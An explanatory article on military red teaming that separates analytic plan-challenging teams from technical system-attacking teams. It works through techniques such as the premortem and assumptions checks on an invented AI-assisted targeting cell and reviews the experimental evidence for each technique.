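# Red teaming military plans and red teaming military systems: which kind suits AI-assisted decisions

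## What are the two kinds of red team?

A red team is a group that an organisation sets up to challenge the organisation's own work. Armed forces use the name for two kinds of group. One reads a plan and looks for claims that nobody has properly checked. The other attacks a system, such as a computer network, a weapon or, more recently, an AI model, to find a way to break it. A commander therefore learns little from hearing that a red team has reviewed something without also knowing which kind of team it was and what it examined.

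An *analytic red team*, which some writers call a decision-support red team, challenges the assumptions, evidence and logic of a plan or decision. A *technical red team* has authority to attack a system as an adversary would, to find weaknesses that a real adversary could exploit.

### The official definitions

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) describes the analytic kind. It defines a red team as a team whose purpose is to subject an organisation's "plans, programmes, ideas and assumptions to rigorous analysis and challenge", and red teaming as the independent use of structured, creative and critical thinking techniques to help someone make a better-informed decision or produce a more robust product. Neither definition mentions an enemy or a machine. The *Red Team Handbook* from the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies, the US Army's former red-team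 school at Fort Leavenworth, similarly describes red teaming as a "flexible cognitive approach to thinking and planning".

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry *red team* gives the US technical definition, a group "authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack or exploitation capabilities" against an organisation's security. The team's purpose is to improve cybersecurity by showing what a successful attack does, and what works for the defenders (the "blue team"), in an operational environment. DARPA, the US military's research agency, applied this definition to AI-enabled battlefield systems when it announced its SABER programme in *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025).

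The US Department of Defense (DoD), which has also styled itself the Department of War since September 2025, keeps a formal instruction for its technical teams. With the Department of Defense's *DoD Cyber Red Teams* (2024) as the source for one column and the UK handbook for the other, the two kinds compare like this:

| | Analytic red team | Technical red team |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A plan, programme or decision, and the assumptions under it | A network, weapon system or data link, and the mission that depends on it |
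| Method | Structured argument: listing assumptions, checking sources, supposing that the plan has failed and asking why | Attack, with permission: finding a vulnerability and exploiting it |
| Product | A written report, a briefing or both | A report on vulnerabilities, exploits, methods and any effects on the mission |
| Customer | The sponsor who set the question, and often the planners too | The organisation that asked for the assessment, working with a programme office or test agency where the system is still in development |

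The Department of Defense's technical ("cyber") red teams can target radio-frequency equipment, control systems and weapons, as well as ordinary networks. The department gives them three jobs. They test systems that it is still acquiring, sometimes openly and in collaboration with the systems' owners. They assess live networks, where only a few "trusted agents" know what the team is doing. In exercises, they play a specific cyber enemy, using that enemy's known techniques. Because the attacks are real, the National Security Agency certifies each team, US Cyber Command accredits it, and the teams report their activity so that nobody mistakes it for a genuine intrusion.

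An analytic red team needs much less apparatus. The UK Ministry of Defence recommends a team of four to eight people, ideally six, that mixes experts in the subject with clear thinkers who know nothing about it. The team does need to be independent of the people whose work it examines. *Red Teams Needed to Critique Military Operations*, from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that US joint doctrine of 2016 called for independence from the main planners, and for "organizationally, physically, and intellectually separate" red and intelligence staffs, each with its own chain for approving its work.

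Both kinds of team may write a report, but a technical team's findings are harder to dismiss. A technical red team that has broken into a network can show that it got in, and the Department of Defense requires the tested organisation to plan how and when it will correct what the team found. (A failed attack is weaker evidence, since a team with more time or skill might have succeeded.) An analytic red team can only argue that a plan depends on an unsupported assumption, and the commander may disagree or never hear the argument. Gerber (2026), who served on US Central Command's red team in 2012–2013, writes in *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?* that planners there acknowledged the alternatives her team proposed, but nothing required them to show those alternatives to the people making the decision.

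### How one name came to cover both

Some of the confusion comes from a deliberately broad definition. In *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a Defense Science Board task force advised the Secretary of Defense to make more use of red teams. It counted surrogate adversaries, devil's advocates, and advisory boards that offer a judgement from outside an organisation's normal processes. The surrogate adversaries alone ranged from the opposing forces at military training centres to teams that try to compromise a computer system. According to the task force, an enterprise sets up all three kinds to challenge itself.

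Two of the task force's examples show how much that covers. Since the early 1970s, a US Navy programme had looked for weaknesses that the Soviet Union, and later other adversaries, might exploit to put American ballistic-missile submarines at risk. It worked from physical principles and operational realities, and left cultural and geopolitical questions aside. In 1998, a committee under Donald Rumsfeld took the data the intelligence agencies already had on foreign ballistic missiles, identified other paths adversaries might take, and reached different conclusions about the threat. Measurement could settle many disputes in the submarine programme but was much less useful to Rumsfeld's committee, which was studying what other governments might decide to do. Calling both red teams is reasonable if the aim is to encourage self-criticism, but it doesn't help a commander choose which kind to ask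 for.

Usage has not settled since. *Don't box in the red team* (Armed Forces Journal, 2012) held that none of the competing meanings was right or wrong, but raised the concern that new joint doctrine would shrink the idea to emulating the operating environment. NATO uses "alternative analysis" for what the British call red teaming. A University at Albany glossary (2019) has a single entry, "Red Team / Red Cell", for whoever acts as the surrogate adversary. Pairing the two terms causes trouble because, according to Gerber, many US commands kept their red cells after they had given up standing red teams, so a headquarters may have people who play the enemy but nobody who questions its own reasoning.

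### Red cells and wargames

A red cell is a group that plays the adversary. The UK Ministry of Defence says a red cell's main purpose is to adopt the viewpoint, or even the persona, of an adversary or another key stakeholder, and that people often confuse red cells with red teams. The cell may estimate the adversary's intentions, draft its plan, or predict how it will react to friendly forces. American writers use the terms more loosely. Ian Sullivan, who has long played the opposing commander in DoD wargames, calls his people "Red Team players" in CIMSEC's *Seven Reflections of a Red Commander*. In *Maximize Your Returns*, the US Army officer Lex Oren (2026) notes that red teams often portray the enemy in wargames, though he wants commanders to use them throughout planning.

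A red cell and a technical red team both imitate the enemy, but a red cell acts on a plan, on paper or in a game, while a technical red team acts on a working system. An analytic red team need not imitate anyone. These categories can overlap. A DoD cyber team that plays the enemy in an exercise is in effect a red cell with real tools, and an analytic red team can use a red cell to test one part of a plan.

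A wargame is a different exercise, in which people play out a plan move by move against an opponent. Planning staffs use it to examine a *course of action*, one candidate way of carrying out a mission, which they compare with others before the commander chooses. According to an article in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, the aim of the wargame in Australian doctrine is to expose flaws in a friendly course of action by setting an adversary's against it. The output is a better version of the friendly course of action.

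Gerber distinguishes red teaming from wargaming, which many officers think challenges a plan enough. She says that wargaming reveals weaknesses in how a plan would run, while red teaming reveals flaws in how planners conceived it, and that a plan can do well in a wargame while resting on a false assumption about partner forces, logistics or politics. This can happen because a game's starting conditions usually come from the plan. Her team questioned an assumption in the 2013 US plans that Afghan security forces could keep the Taliban from retaking control after the international mission ended. If someone had built a wargame on such a plan and given the Afghan units the strength it assumed, the friendly side might have won every time, but the wins would not have been evidence for the assumption, because it was one of the inputs. A careful designer could vary the strength of those units, but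 only after somebody had thought to doubt it.

A staff can combine the methods by using them in sequence. *A better way to use red teams*, in Armed Forces Journal, describes a hypothetical "Arctic Command" where two red-team members with planning experience join the planners from the start and stay while the staff analyses the mission and develops courses of action. By the wargame they have begun to withdraw, but they make sure the red cell players understand the plan, without revealing details that would skew the test.

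### An invented example: the targeting cell

Before it fights, a force writes a *concept of operations*, a statement of how it intends to use its people, units and equipment to reach an objective. The concept rests on *planning assumptions*, which are claims that nobody knows to be true but that the plan needs in order to proceed. More and more of these concepts also depend on an *AI decision support system*, software that uses AI to process information and offer assessments or recommendations to a human, who then decides.

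In a hypothetical army division of about 20,000 soldiers, a targeting cell at headquarters decides what the division should strike and with which weapon. The cell has an AI decision support system that takes in a list of available weapons and reports from drones, radars and other sensors, and proposes 60 pairings of a target with a weapon every hour. Each pairing goes to one of two officers, who must approve or reject it within two minutes. Approved pairings go to the firing units. The officer sees one proposal at a time and does not compare it with alternatives, as a staff does when it weighs several courses of action.

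Sixty pairings an hour between two officers is thirty each, or 360 each over a twelve-hour shift. If every decision takes the full two minutes that the concept allows, the officers have no time left to telephone a unit, consult each other or leave the desk. If one pairing in ten takes three minutes, the average rises to 2.1 minutes, the two officers together clear about 57 an hour, and a backlog grows by roughly three an hour. If one officer steps away, it grows by at least thirty an hour. The cell runs comfortably only when most decisions take well under two minutes, so the officers gain any spare time by spending less time checking.

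A concept of operations for this cell could easily be a page long and sound sensible. It would take at least the following for granted:

- The sensor reports and databases behind each pairing are accurate and recent, including the records of where friendly troops and civilians are.
- The tool works about as well in this war, against this enemy, as it did in trials.
- The enemy cannot easily deceive the tool or tamper with it.
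- Two minutes or less is enough for a tired officer to spot a bad pairing, and the screen shows what the officer would need in order to spot it.
- An officer who has approved two hundred sensible pairings will still reject the next one if it is wrong.
- The targets that the tool leaves out do not matter much, since the officers never see them.
- Striking up to 60 targets an hour brings the division closer to its objective, and the ammunition will last.
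- If the tool fails, the cell can go back to working by hand.

Only some of these are about the tool. The one about the objective would be open to doubt even if the tool never made a mistake.

If this arrangement were unsound, it is not clear who would notice. The two officers are the obvious candidates, but they see only single pairings and have no time to spare. The developer knows how the tool did in trials but may know very little about the shift pattern. A technical red team, if somebody asked for one, would attack the tool, and its customer would mainly want to know what to repair. A wargame designer for the division might well take 60 reviewed pairings an hour as a given. Questioning the whole arrangement is the job of an analytic red team, and the division may not have one. Oren reports that the US Army lacks trained red-team members at division, brigade and battalion level. His search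 of an Army staffing database in September 2024 found 235 positions for them across the active Army, the National Guard and the Army Reserve. He is arguing for more such positions, and the count leaves out trained people in other jobs, but it makes it unlikely that a trained red-team member works near this targeting cell.

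## How does an analytic red team examine a plan?

Suppose the division with the targeting cell borrows a trained red team for a week. The team would probably work from one of two handbooks, the American one from Fort Leavenworth or the British one from 2021. The two share many techniques, but the Americans organise the subject around habits of mind and the British around the stages of a decision.

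### Four pillars and four stages

The University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies (UFMCS) taught from 2005 on the premise that plans fail for ordinary and fairly predictable reasons. Planners who are short of time take a shortcut, treat a new situation as a repeat of an old one, or hear a senior officer's opinion and keep their own to themselves. UFMCS built its curriculum on four pillars meant to counter this:

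- Applied critical thinking, which means taking arguments apart, testing assumptions and analogies, and looking for alternatives.
- Cultural empathy, or working out why another group acts as it does, even when the planners find its behaviour abhorrent.
- Self-awareness about the beliefs and habits that shape one's own decisions. Students kept a daily journal and took turns telling the class their own stories.
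- Mitigation of groupthink, the term that the psychologist Irving Janis popularised for the pressure that leads a close-knit group to agree too early.

Many of the tools for countering groupthink hide who had which idea, or control who speaks when. In one of them, "5 Will Get You 25", everyone writes an idea on a card and the cards go round the room five times. Each time, whoever holds a card scores it from 1 to 5 on the back without looking at the earlier scores, so the highest possible total is 25. The group therefore scores a captain's doubt on the same terms as a colonel's proposal, which rarely happens in a headquarters where everyone's rank is visible.

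The UK Ministry of Defence divides a decision into four stages and assigns techniques to each. It also separates quick techniques from deliberate ones. A "red team mindset" means using the quick techniques routinely on one's own work when time is short. The deliberate techniques are for harder problems and can take several hours, and the ministry thinks a separate team should ideally carry them out.

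| Stage | What goes wrong | Quick techniques | Deliberate techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | The staff looks in the wrong place or stops looking too soon | Everyone speaks once before anyone speaks twice, seniors last; redefining the issue | Checking sources; assumptions review; mapping stakeholders |
| Sense-making | The staff misjudges a risk or bends evidence to fit a strong opinion | "What if" analysis; structured self-critique | Mapping the argument; analysis of competing hypotheses |
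| Decision-taking | The staff clings to a familiar idea or takes the obvious one | Assumptions check; brainstorming; imagining extreme cases; guarding against groupthink | Building several scenarios of the future |
| Planning | The staff is overconfident or forgets the outside world | Devil's advocacy; looking at the plan from outside | Premortem; red cells |

The mindset is a reasonable answer to a shortage of red teams, which the ministry describes as slow to set up and a burden on overstretched organisations. But a planner who runs a quick check on his own plan lacks the independence that the ministry's own definition of red teaming requires. The ministry partly acknowledges this problem. It says that playing devil's advocate against one's own plan is difficult, and warns that a token effort can leave people more confident in a plan that nobody has really tested.

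### When the team acts

In the US Army's military decision-making process, the staff receives a mission, analyses it, develops courses of action, then wargames and compares them. The commander approves one, and the staff writes the order. In version 7 of the UFMCS handbook, the school wrote that red teaming belongs "Everywhere" in planning.

UFMCS gave more specific advice about individual techniques in version 9. It recommended the key assumptions check at the start of a project, but also at any time before the staff settles its judgements. It recommended the premortem just before the wargame. This timing makes sense because a doubt about one of the game's starting conditions is most useful while the designer can still change that condition. A staff that has just spent days gaming a course of action may also be less willing to hear that it depends on a guess.

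### The key assumptions check

UFMCS adopted this exercise from *Structured Analytic Techniques*, a book by Heuer and Pherson. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Write the plan's main line of reasoning where everyone can see it.
2. List every premise, stated or unstated, that the reasoning needs.
3. Ask whether each premise must be true and whether it holds under all conditions. Strike out any that the plan could do without.
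4. For each one left, ask how confident the staff is and why, what could undermine it, whether it used to be true but no longer is, and how the plan would change if it were false.
5. Number the survivors on a board and draw a line wherever one influences or depends on another. Question the one with the most lines first.

The UK Ministry of Defence has a quick and a deliberate version of the check on assumptions. In the quick version, the red team asks only how valid each assumption is and what happens if it is wrong. In the deliberate version, the team also asks questions such as whether the assumption is time-sensitive, then rates each assumption as supported, caveated or unsupported. The ministry suggests finding unstated assumptions by looking for phrases such as "typically", "generally" and "experience has shown".

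That tip will catch some assumptions, but it would miss the most important one in the targeting cell. The sentence "An officer approves or rejects each pairing within two minutes" contains no such phrase. It reads as an instruction, but it depends on the assumption that somebody can follow it. A team examining a concept of operations should probably check the instructions as well as the claims, and ask what would have to be true for a tired person to carry out each one.

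For the sake of the example, suppose that the only evidence behind the cell's concept is a trial by the developer, in which fresh reviewers judged pairings in a quiet room. Five of the assumptions might then come out like this:

| Planning assumption | Question that exposes it | Rating | Possible change to the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two minutes are enough to judge a pairing | How long does an officer need in the tenth hour of a shift? | Unsupported | Run a timed trial; lower the rate or add officers |
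| The records of friendly troops are recent | How old is a record by the time the pairing reaches the screen? | Caveated: true if units report on time | Show the age of each record; block pairings that rest on old ones |
| The tool works as well as it did in trials | Were the terrain, weather and enemy equipment the same? | Caveated | Test again on data from this theatre |
| The cell can go back to working by hand | Who last did it, and how many pairings an hour did they manage? | Unsupported | Rehearse it; plan for a lower rate |
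| Up to 60 strikes an hour serve the objective | Which enemy action are the strikes supposed to prevent? | Unsupported | Ask the commander to state the effect he wants |

The two-minute assumption probably depends on the most other assumptions. If the records are old, the officer has to telephone a unit, which uses up the two minutes. If the tool makes more mistakes than it did in the trial, or the enemy deceives it, the officer has more errors to catch in the same time. If the screen leaves out something the officer needs, extra time at the screen won't help. A vehicle travelling at 30 km/h covers a kilometre in two minutes, so a friendly unit could drive into the target area while the officer is still deciding, even if the record was correct when the pairing appeared.

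The team cannot settle any of this by discussion, but the check gives a reason to run a trial. Somebody has to put officers in front of the screen late in a shift, mix known bad pairings in with good ones, and count how many of the bad ones the officers let through.

UFMCS also taught a way of putting numbers on a list of assumptions. Each participant writes down anonymously how likely each assumption is to hold. The team averages the answers for each assumption and multiplies the averages together. In the school's example there are six assumptions:

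$$0.75 \times 0.80 \times 0.82 \times 0.88 \times 0.90 \times 0.93 \approx 0.36$$

The chance that all six assumptions hold is about 36%, and the chance that at least one fails is about 64%. One line of the handbook mislabels the 36% as the chance that at least one assumption is invalid, though a later line is correct. Multiplying the probabilities helps because none of the six assumptions looks alarming alone.

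The multiplication treats the assumptions as independent, and in the targeting cell they clearly aren't. If assumptions tend to fail together, the chance that all of them hold is higher than the product. For the six above, that chance could be from 8% to 75%, depending on how the failures overlap. With eight assumptions at 90% each, the product is 43%, but the chance could be as high as 90%. The input probabilities are also only opinions, so the result is better for deciding what to examine than whether to go ahead.

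### Four ways of seeing

This technique compares how two parties, X and Y, see themselves and each other. The team draws a grid with four cells: how X sees X, how X sees Y, how Y sees X and how Y sees Y. It fills in one cell at a time and then looks for common ground, opposition and likely misunderstandings.

The UK Ministry of Defence does not use Pearl Harbor to illustrate the grid, but its account of the events before the attack in December 1941 fits well:

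| | View of the United States | View of Japan |
|---|---|---|
| The United States | It is using an oil embargo to bring Japan to the negotiating table | It doubts that it could win a long war, so it will not risk an attack |
| Japan | It will accept a blow to its Pacific fleet and quickly settle | It stands to lose the expansion it wants, so a risky attack is worth making |

The Americans knew from intelligence reports that the Japanese authorities thought an attack was risky, and assumed that Japan would weigh the risk as the United States would. Listing more facts about Japanese industry would not have corrected this assumption, because the Americans had missed the difference between the two cells in the right-hand column. A team that had filled in the bottom row from Japanese sources might have noticed that difference, although it is easier to see in hindsight.

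UFMCS warned that a situation seldom involves only two parties. A grid for three parties needs nine cells, and one for five needs 25. UFMCS also warned that filling in the cells takes thorough research. Without it, the team fills in the other side's half of the grid with its own guesses, which defeats the purpose. To limit the size, the UK Ministry of Defence first lists perhaps 20 or 30 stakeholders, plots each by its importance and its support for the plan, and makes a grid only for the critical ones. The team then writes down what concrete action would get each of them to drop a concern or actively help.

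The obvious second party for the targeting cell is the enemy. The division may see the cell as fast and precise, while an enemy commander who has watched it for a week may conclude that it shoots at whatever its sensors report, and start building decoys. A grid for an allied unit in the next sector is also worth making, since UFMCS asked teams to consider how each party defines legitimate targets and acceptable weapons.

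### The analysis of competing hypotheses

A plan sometimes depends on a factual question with several plausible answers. Heuer introduced a technique for such questions in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*. The team makes a matrix with the possible answers, or hypotheses, as columns and the pieces of evidence as rows. It then works across each row, judging whether that piece of evidence is consistent with each hypothesis, inconsistent with it, or neither. The aim is to eliminate hypotheses, and the one with the least evidence against it ranks first.

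UFMCS gave a scored example in which analysts try to identify which of five suspects bombed a checkpoint. An inconsistent item of evidence scores −1, and an item that is consistent or neither scores 0. The team multiplies each score by the evidence's credibility and relevance, each rated high (2), medium (1) or low (0).

| Evidence | Weight | Suspect 1 | Suspect 2 | Suspect 3 | Suspect 4 | Suspect 5 |
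|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observers saw suspects 1, 2, 3 and 5 watching the checkpoint | 1 × 2 = 2 | Consistent, 0 | Consistent, 0 | Consistent, 0 | Inconsistent, −2 | Consistent, 0 |
| Suspects 3, 4 and 5 complained in the local news about limits on movement | 1 × 2 = 2 | Inconsistent, −2 | Inconsistent, −2 | Neither, 0 | Neither, 0 | Neither, 0 |
| Intercepted phone calls linked suspects 4 and 5 to acquiring a detonator | 2 × 2 = 4 | Inconsistent, −4 | Inconsistent, −4 | Inconsistent, −4 | Consistent, 0 | Consistent, 0 |
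| Total | | −6 | −6 | −4 | −2 | 0 |

Suspect 5 comes out as the most likely bomber. Consistent evidence adds nothing to the score because it often fits several hypotheses and so does little to favour any one of them. The sighting at the checkpoint fits four of the five suspects, so analysts who already favoured suspect 1 or suspect 3 could each cite it as confirmation. If the team counted only the consistent items, suspects 1 to 4 would tie with one each, but the inconsistent items separate them. One solid contradiction can be enough to reject a hypothesis. Scoring this way also helps counter people's tendency to look for support for what they already believe.

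The team should then ask what happens if a key item is wrong. Without the intercepted calls, suspects 3 and 5 tie at 0 and the other three tie at −2. Most of the case against suspect 5 therefore depends on one intercept, and the commander should know that.

The scores in this example also depend heavily on how the team marks the table. Every "inconsistent" means that a suspect was absent from a report. Suspects 1 and 2 lose points for not complaining to the press, although a bomber has good reasons to keep quiet. Marked the same way, a sixth suspect who stayed away from the checkpoint, the newspapers and the telephone would score −8, the lowest of all, although he could be a careful bomber. If the team marked all these absences as "neither", every suspect would score 0 and the matrix would be useless.

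The absence of something can count as evidence, and both handbooks tell teams to consider it, but it only means much when somebody was looking in the right place and would probably have seen something. The detonator calls matter because they are much more likely if suspect 4 or 5 is the bomber than if suspect 1 is, but this scheme can only show that by marking the other suspects down. It also cannot handle suspects 4 and 5 working together, because the UK Ministry of Defence asks for hypotheses that exclude one another. The matrix is probably most useful as a record of who judged what, so that a second analyst can find the cell where they disagree.

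In the targeting cell, the technique would suit a question such as why the tool has suddenly doubled its proposals in one valley. The enemy may be massing there or setting out decoys, or the tool may be counting the same trucks twice because two sensors reported them. An increase in reported vehicles fits all three explanations, so it doesn't help distinguish them. A drone flight that found cold engines and no tracks on the ground would be strong evidence against massing but hardly any against decoys.

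### The premortem

In a premortem, the leader announces that the plan has failed and asks everyone to explain why, rather than asking whether it could fail. UFMCS took the exercise from the psychologist Gary Klein's *Sources of Power*. Participants, who must at least know the plan, spend several minutes writing down reasons on their own. The leader then goes round the room collecting one reason at a time until nobody has any left. Under UFMCS rules, nobody may criticise a suggestion during this stage, even by groaning or rolling their eyes. Afterwards the group returns to the plan, assigns someone to work out a fix for each problem, and keeps the list for later review.

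The UK Ministry of Defence adds a useful step in which the team defines what failure looks like, names a handful of immediate causes, and traces each one back to what brought it about. The team stops when it reaches an action or decision in the plan, because the commander can change that.

A premortem on the targeting cell might begin with the announcement that on the third day the division shelled one of its own reconnaissance platoons. One chain of causes could run like this:

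1. The guns fired because an officer had approved the pairing.
2. The officer approved it because the screen showed no friendly troops near the target.
3. The screen was wrong because the platoon had moved early, and its report was still waiting for a clerk to enter it.
4. The officer did not telephone to check because fourteen other pairings were waiting.
5. They were waiting because the concept sends 60 pairings an hour to two officers and has no rule for what happens when they fall behind.

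The chain stops at the last item because that item is a decision in the plan. Nobody in the chain did anything very foolish. Warning officers to be more careful, the natural response to an accident like this, would leave the cause in place. It might be better to let officers halt the flow of proposals, or to make proposals expire instead of piling up.

Other participants would bring other failures:

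- The guns run short of ammunition. If the officers approve four pairings in five, the firing units receive 48 missions an hour, or 1,152 a day. The supply staff may never have seen that figure.
- The tool goes down for six hours and 360 proposals never arrive. The people who knew how to do the work by hand have moved to other jobs.
- Both officers change shift at the same minute. The new pair do not know that their predecessors rejected the same bus depot three times overnight, and they approve it on its fourth appearance.
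- The division strikes a thousand targets in a day, and the enemy counter-attacks anyway with units that its sensors barely saw.

The assumptions check works from what the plan states or implies. It might never have reached the shift change, because the concept of operations doesn't mention shifts. The premortem depends more on who takes part. A group of only planners may not think of ammunition, so the team should invite someone from the guns and someone from supply. The premortem also doesn't estimate how likely each failure is, so a vivid story about shelling a friendly platoon may well get more attention than a duller but more likely problem.

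### What the team delivers, and to whom

A red team needs a sponsor, usually the commander or someone acting for him. The UK Ministry of Defence says the sponsor should define the scope, give the team enough authority and be ready to act on the findings, which the team's leader normally delivers. The ministry wants conclusions to be fair and impersonal without avoiding hard truths. Among other risks, it warns that planners may resent the team and that an unscrupulous sponsor may use it to do a "hatchet job" on work he already dislikes.

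American guidance differs on how visible a red team should be. Version 7 of the UFMCS handbook advises that the team should ideally belong to the commander, though it might work directly for the chief of staff, and that it works best behind the scenes, helping the staff without taking credit. This advice is somewhat at odds with the separate approval chain in the 2016 joint guidance, Joint Doctrine Note 1-16.

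A team that raises objections quietly keeps the planners' goodwill and can get a bad assumption fixed before anyone has to defend it publicly. But if the planners decline to fix it, the commander may never learn that anybody objected, which is close to what Gerber described at Central Command. A separate reporting chain guarantees that the objection is passed up, but probably makes the planners more guarded about showing the team unfinished work. A team could start quietly and keep the formal route for objections that the planners have heard and rejected, if the commander agrees to this at the outset.

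For the targeting cell, the team could fit its report on a page. It might advise the commander that no evidence supports the two-minute limit and that a two-day trial with planted errors would provide some. It might also recommend that until then the cell take no more than 30 pairings an hour, which gives each officer four minutes per pairing. The commander could still insist on 60 an hour, but he would know he was relying on an untested guess about his officers.

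## Does analytic red teaming work, and why did the US Army cut it back?

The commander of the invented division now has a page of objections to his targeting cell. How seriously he should take them depends partly on whether the techniques that produced them find real problems. Researchers have run controlled experiments on the premortem, the analysis of competing hypotheses, and devil's advocacy, in which someone is assigned to argue against the group's preferred view. Most of these experiments are small, and very few followed a plan through to execution.

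### The premortem

When Gary Klein recommended the premortem to business readers in 2007, he cited a single experiment, from 1989. It found that people came up with about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined it had already happened, but the experimenters did not assess whether the reasons were any good. According to Collins, in *The premortem*, Klein instead wrote that imagining this made people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons.

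Veinott, Klein and Wiggins tested the premortem technique in 2010. As Collins describes it, 178 university students evaluated a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak, under one of five conditions. Confidence in the plan fell about twice as much among students who did a premortem as among those who listed either pros and cons or only cons. After the students suggested solutions, confidence also recovered most in the premortem group.

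A fall in confidence is only an improvement if people were overconfident in the plan. A technique that made people equally doubtful about good and bad plans would produce the same fall. The recovery in confidence is also hard to interpret, because the students' solutions may have improved the plan, or the students may just have felt better for having proposed some.

The effect on confidence does seem to replicate. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, gave 53 students a university's plan for dealing with a possible security breach. Confidence fell more among those who imagined that the plan had failed than among those who imagined success or did an unrelated task. In a second experiment, with 43 students, groups and individuals doing a premortem showed no significant difference in confidence. This may not mean that a busy staff could give the job to one officer, because the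 students probably all knew much the same things, while the members of a military staff don't.

Gallop and colleagues ran a more useful experiment in 2016, because they had judges score what the teams produced. Collins reports that 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, in teams of four to six, spent 45 minutes on a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo. Each team had learned either the premortem or ordinary brainstorming. A panel of senior academics, who did not know which technique a team had used, scored every risk for creativity and plausibility. The premortem teams found significantly more risks that scored well on both, and suggested more effective changes to the plan. They were also better at finding risks that people had missed in the historical case behind the exercise. However, the 101 people made up only 17 to 25 teams, which is a small sample, and brainstorming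 is a fairly weak comparison.

A test with 52 Army cadets came closer to military planning. Teams of cadets completed six timed field exercises, half of them with a premortem and half with a standard military method of evaluating a plan. With the premortem, they committed fewer fouls and fixated less, and they took no longer to plan or carry out the task. This is probably the most encouraging result for a commander because it concerns how the plan went, not only how people felt about it. However, a short exercise for cadets is very different from a campaign plan.

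Gandhi (2021) compared the premortem with other exercises in three preregistered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 participants in all. (In a preregistered study, the researcher commits to the design before collecting the data.) The premortem reduced overconfidence, especially compared with imagining a good outcome. But it also made people more inclined to blame failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck, than on their own skill or effort, and it made them no more likely than the other participants to take action to improve their results.

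A staff that blames an imagined failure on bad luck has no reason to change its plan. The UK Ministry of Defence adds a step in which the team traces each failure back to a decision in the plan. This might help, though Gandhi's comparison did not include it.

The other result comes from *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023), which studied ten teams, 68 people in all, early in a year-long project to make a video game. On average, each team listed 17.8 reasons why its project might fail and 16.7 ways to prevent it. Few teams scaled back their designs, even though excessive complexity, such as too many levels, was among their main worries. The equivalent in the targeting cell would be a staff that agrees and records that two officers cannot properly check 60 pairings an hour, then leaves the number at 60.

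### The analysis of competing hypotheses

The evidence for this technique is worse, although intelligence agencies have taught it widely. In *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) randomly divided 50 UK intelligence analysts into two groups. One group had just trained in the technique and had to use all eight steps, while the other could work however it liked.

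The analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a detainee belonged to. They knew the size of each tribe and how common 12 characteristics were in it, so the researchers could calculate the right answer with Bayes' theorem, which combines how common each tribe is with how well the evidence fits it. (They assumed that the characteristics were independent of one another within a tribe.) Two of the 12 characteristics are enough to show how the problem worked:

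| | Acanda (hostile) | Bango (friendly) | Conda (hostile) | Dengo (friendly) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the population | 5% | 20% | 30% | 45% |
| Members under 40, like the detainee | 10% | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Members who speak Zimban, like the detainee | 75% | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| Calculated probability, using all 12 characteristics | 8% | 15% | 46% | 31% |

Dengo is the largest tribe, but the evidence fits Conda well enough to put it ahead. The analysts who used the technique missed the calculated probabilities by 26 percentage points on average, compared with 21 for the other analysts and 33 for random guesses. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the technique helped. Neither group was clearly better at ranking the tribes. The four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but their total averaged 177% in the trained group and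 154% in the other.

The one clear benefit of the training was that the trained analysts were much better at judging which characteristics helped tell the tribes apart. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.68 with the calculated usefulness, against 0.17 in the other group. But their better ratings did not lead to more accurate answers.

A defender of the technique could reply that real intelligence problems don't come with percentages, and that a matrix may help more when the facts are messy. With 25 analysts in each group, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit. The two groups may have worked more alike than intended. In 2019, Dhami, Belton and Mandel examined the analysts' written work and found that 80% of the untrained group had drawn up a similar matrix without being asked. Most of the trained group had counted evidence in favour of a hypothesis, which the method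 excludes from the score. So the experiment is better evidence about training people in the full procedure than about drawing a matrix.

Later experiments also give little support for the technique. Among 191 law students judging a suspect's guilt, those who learned it reached much the same judgements as those who had only read about cognitive bias. Both groups mostly asked questions that could clear the suspect. There is also some doubt about how common the underlying problem is. Of 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets, about two-thirds weighed the evidence for and against each hypothesis, and only 19% relied on supporting evidence alone. Nine of the 62 relied only on evidence against, as the technique recommends. Just three of those nine changed their answer when the credibility of the evidence changed, while nearly everyone who had weighed both kinds did. Nine people are too few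 to prove much, but they were following the same scoring rule that caused problems in the checkpoint example.

Adjusting the UK analysts' probabilities afterwards so that they added up to 100% did make them more accurate. For example, if an analyst gives four probabilities of 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, they total 120%, so five points are taken off each. Corrections of this kind cut the average error from 23 points to 15. Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts cut it to 9, a total reduction of 61%, and groups of two or three were enough for most of the gain from averaging.

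The 61% somewhat overstates what the analysts collectively knew. Mandel and colleagues found that averaging random numbers reduced the error by a similar amount, because averaging removes extreme guesses. But only averaging the analysts' answers also ranked the tribes more accurately. A red team could therefore reasonably ask several people for separate estimates and average them, as the school at Fort Leavenworth recommended for planning assumptions. Averaging separate estimates has better support than the school's scored matrix.

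### Devil's advocates and real dissenters

Oren wants red teams to use devil's advocates. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth argues that they are a poor substitute for people who really disagree.

Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment that compared sincere dissent with devil's advocacy. Each participant considered how much compensation to award in a case and saw arguments that seemed to come from other members of her group, but that the experimenters had written in advance. Two of the others shared her preference for a low award. In some groups a third, person B, agreed as well. In the rest, B argued for a high award, either sincerely or because the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B's arguments were identical either way. Afterwards each participant listed her thoughts about the case, and the researchers counted how many were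 the participant's own and how many paraphrased somebody else.

In that first comparison, the devil's advocate seemed mainly to prompt people to think of more support for what they already believed. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) then varied whether the group knew the advocate's real opinion, and measured the number and quality of the solutions people produced. The real dissenter was again more effective. According to Varol's (2018) summary, groups with an appointed devil's advocate did little better at original thinking than groups with no dissenter.

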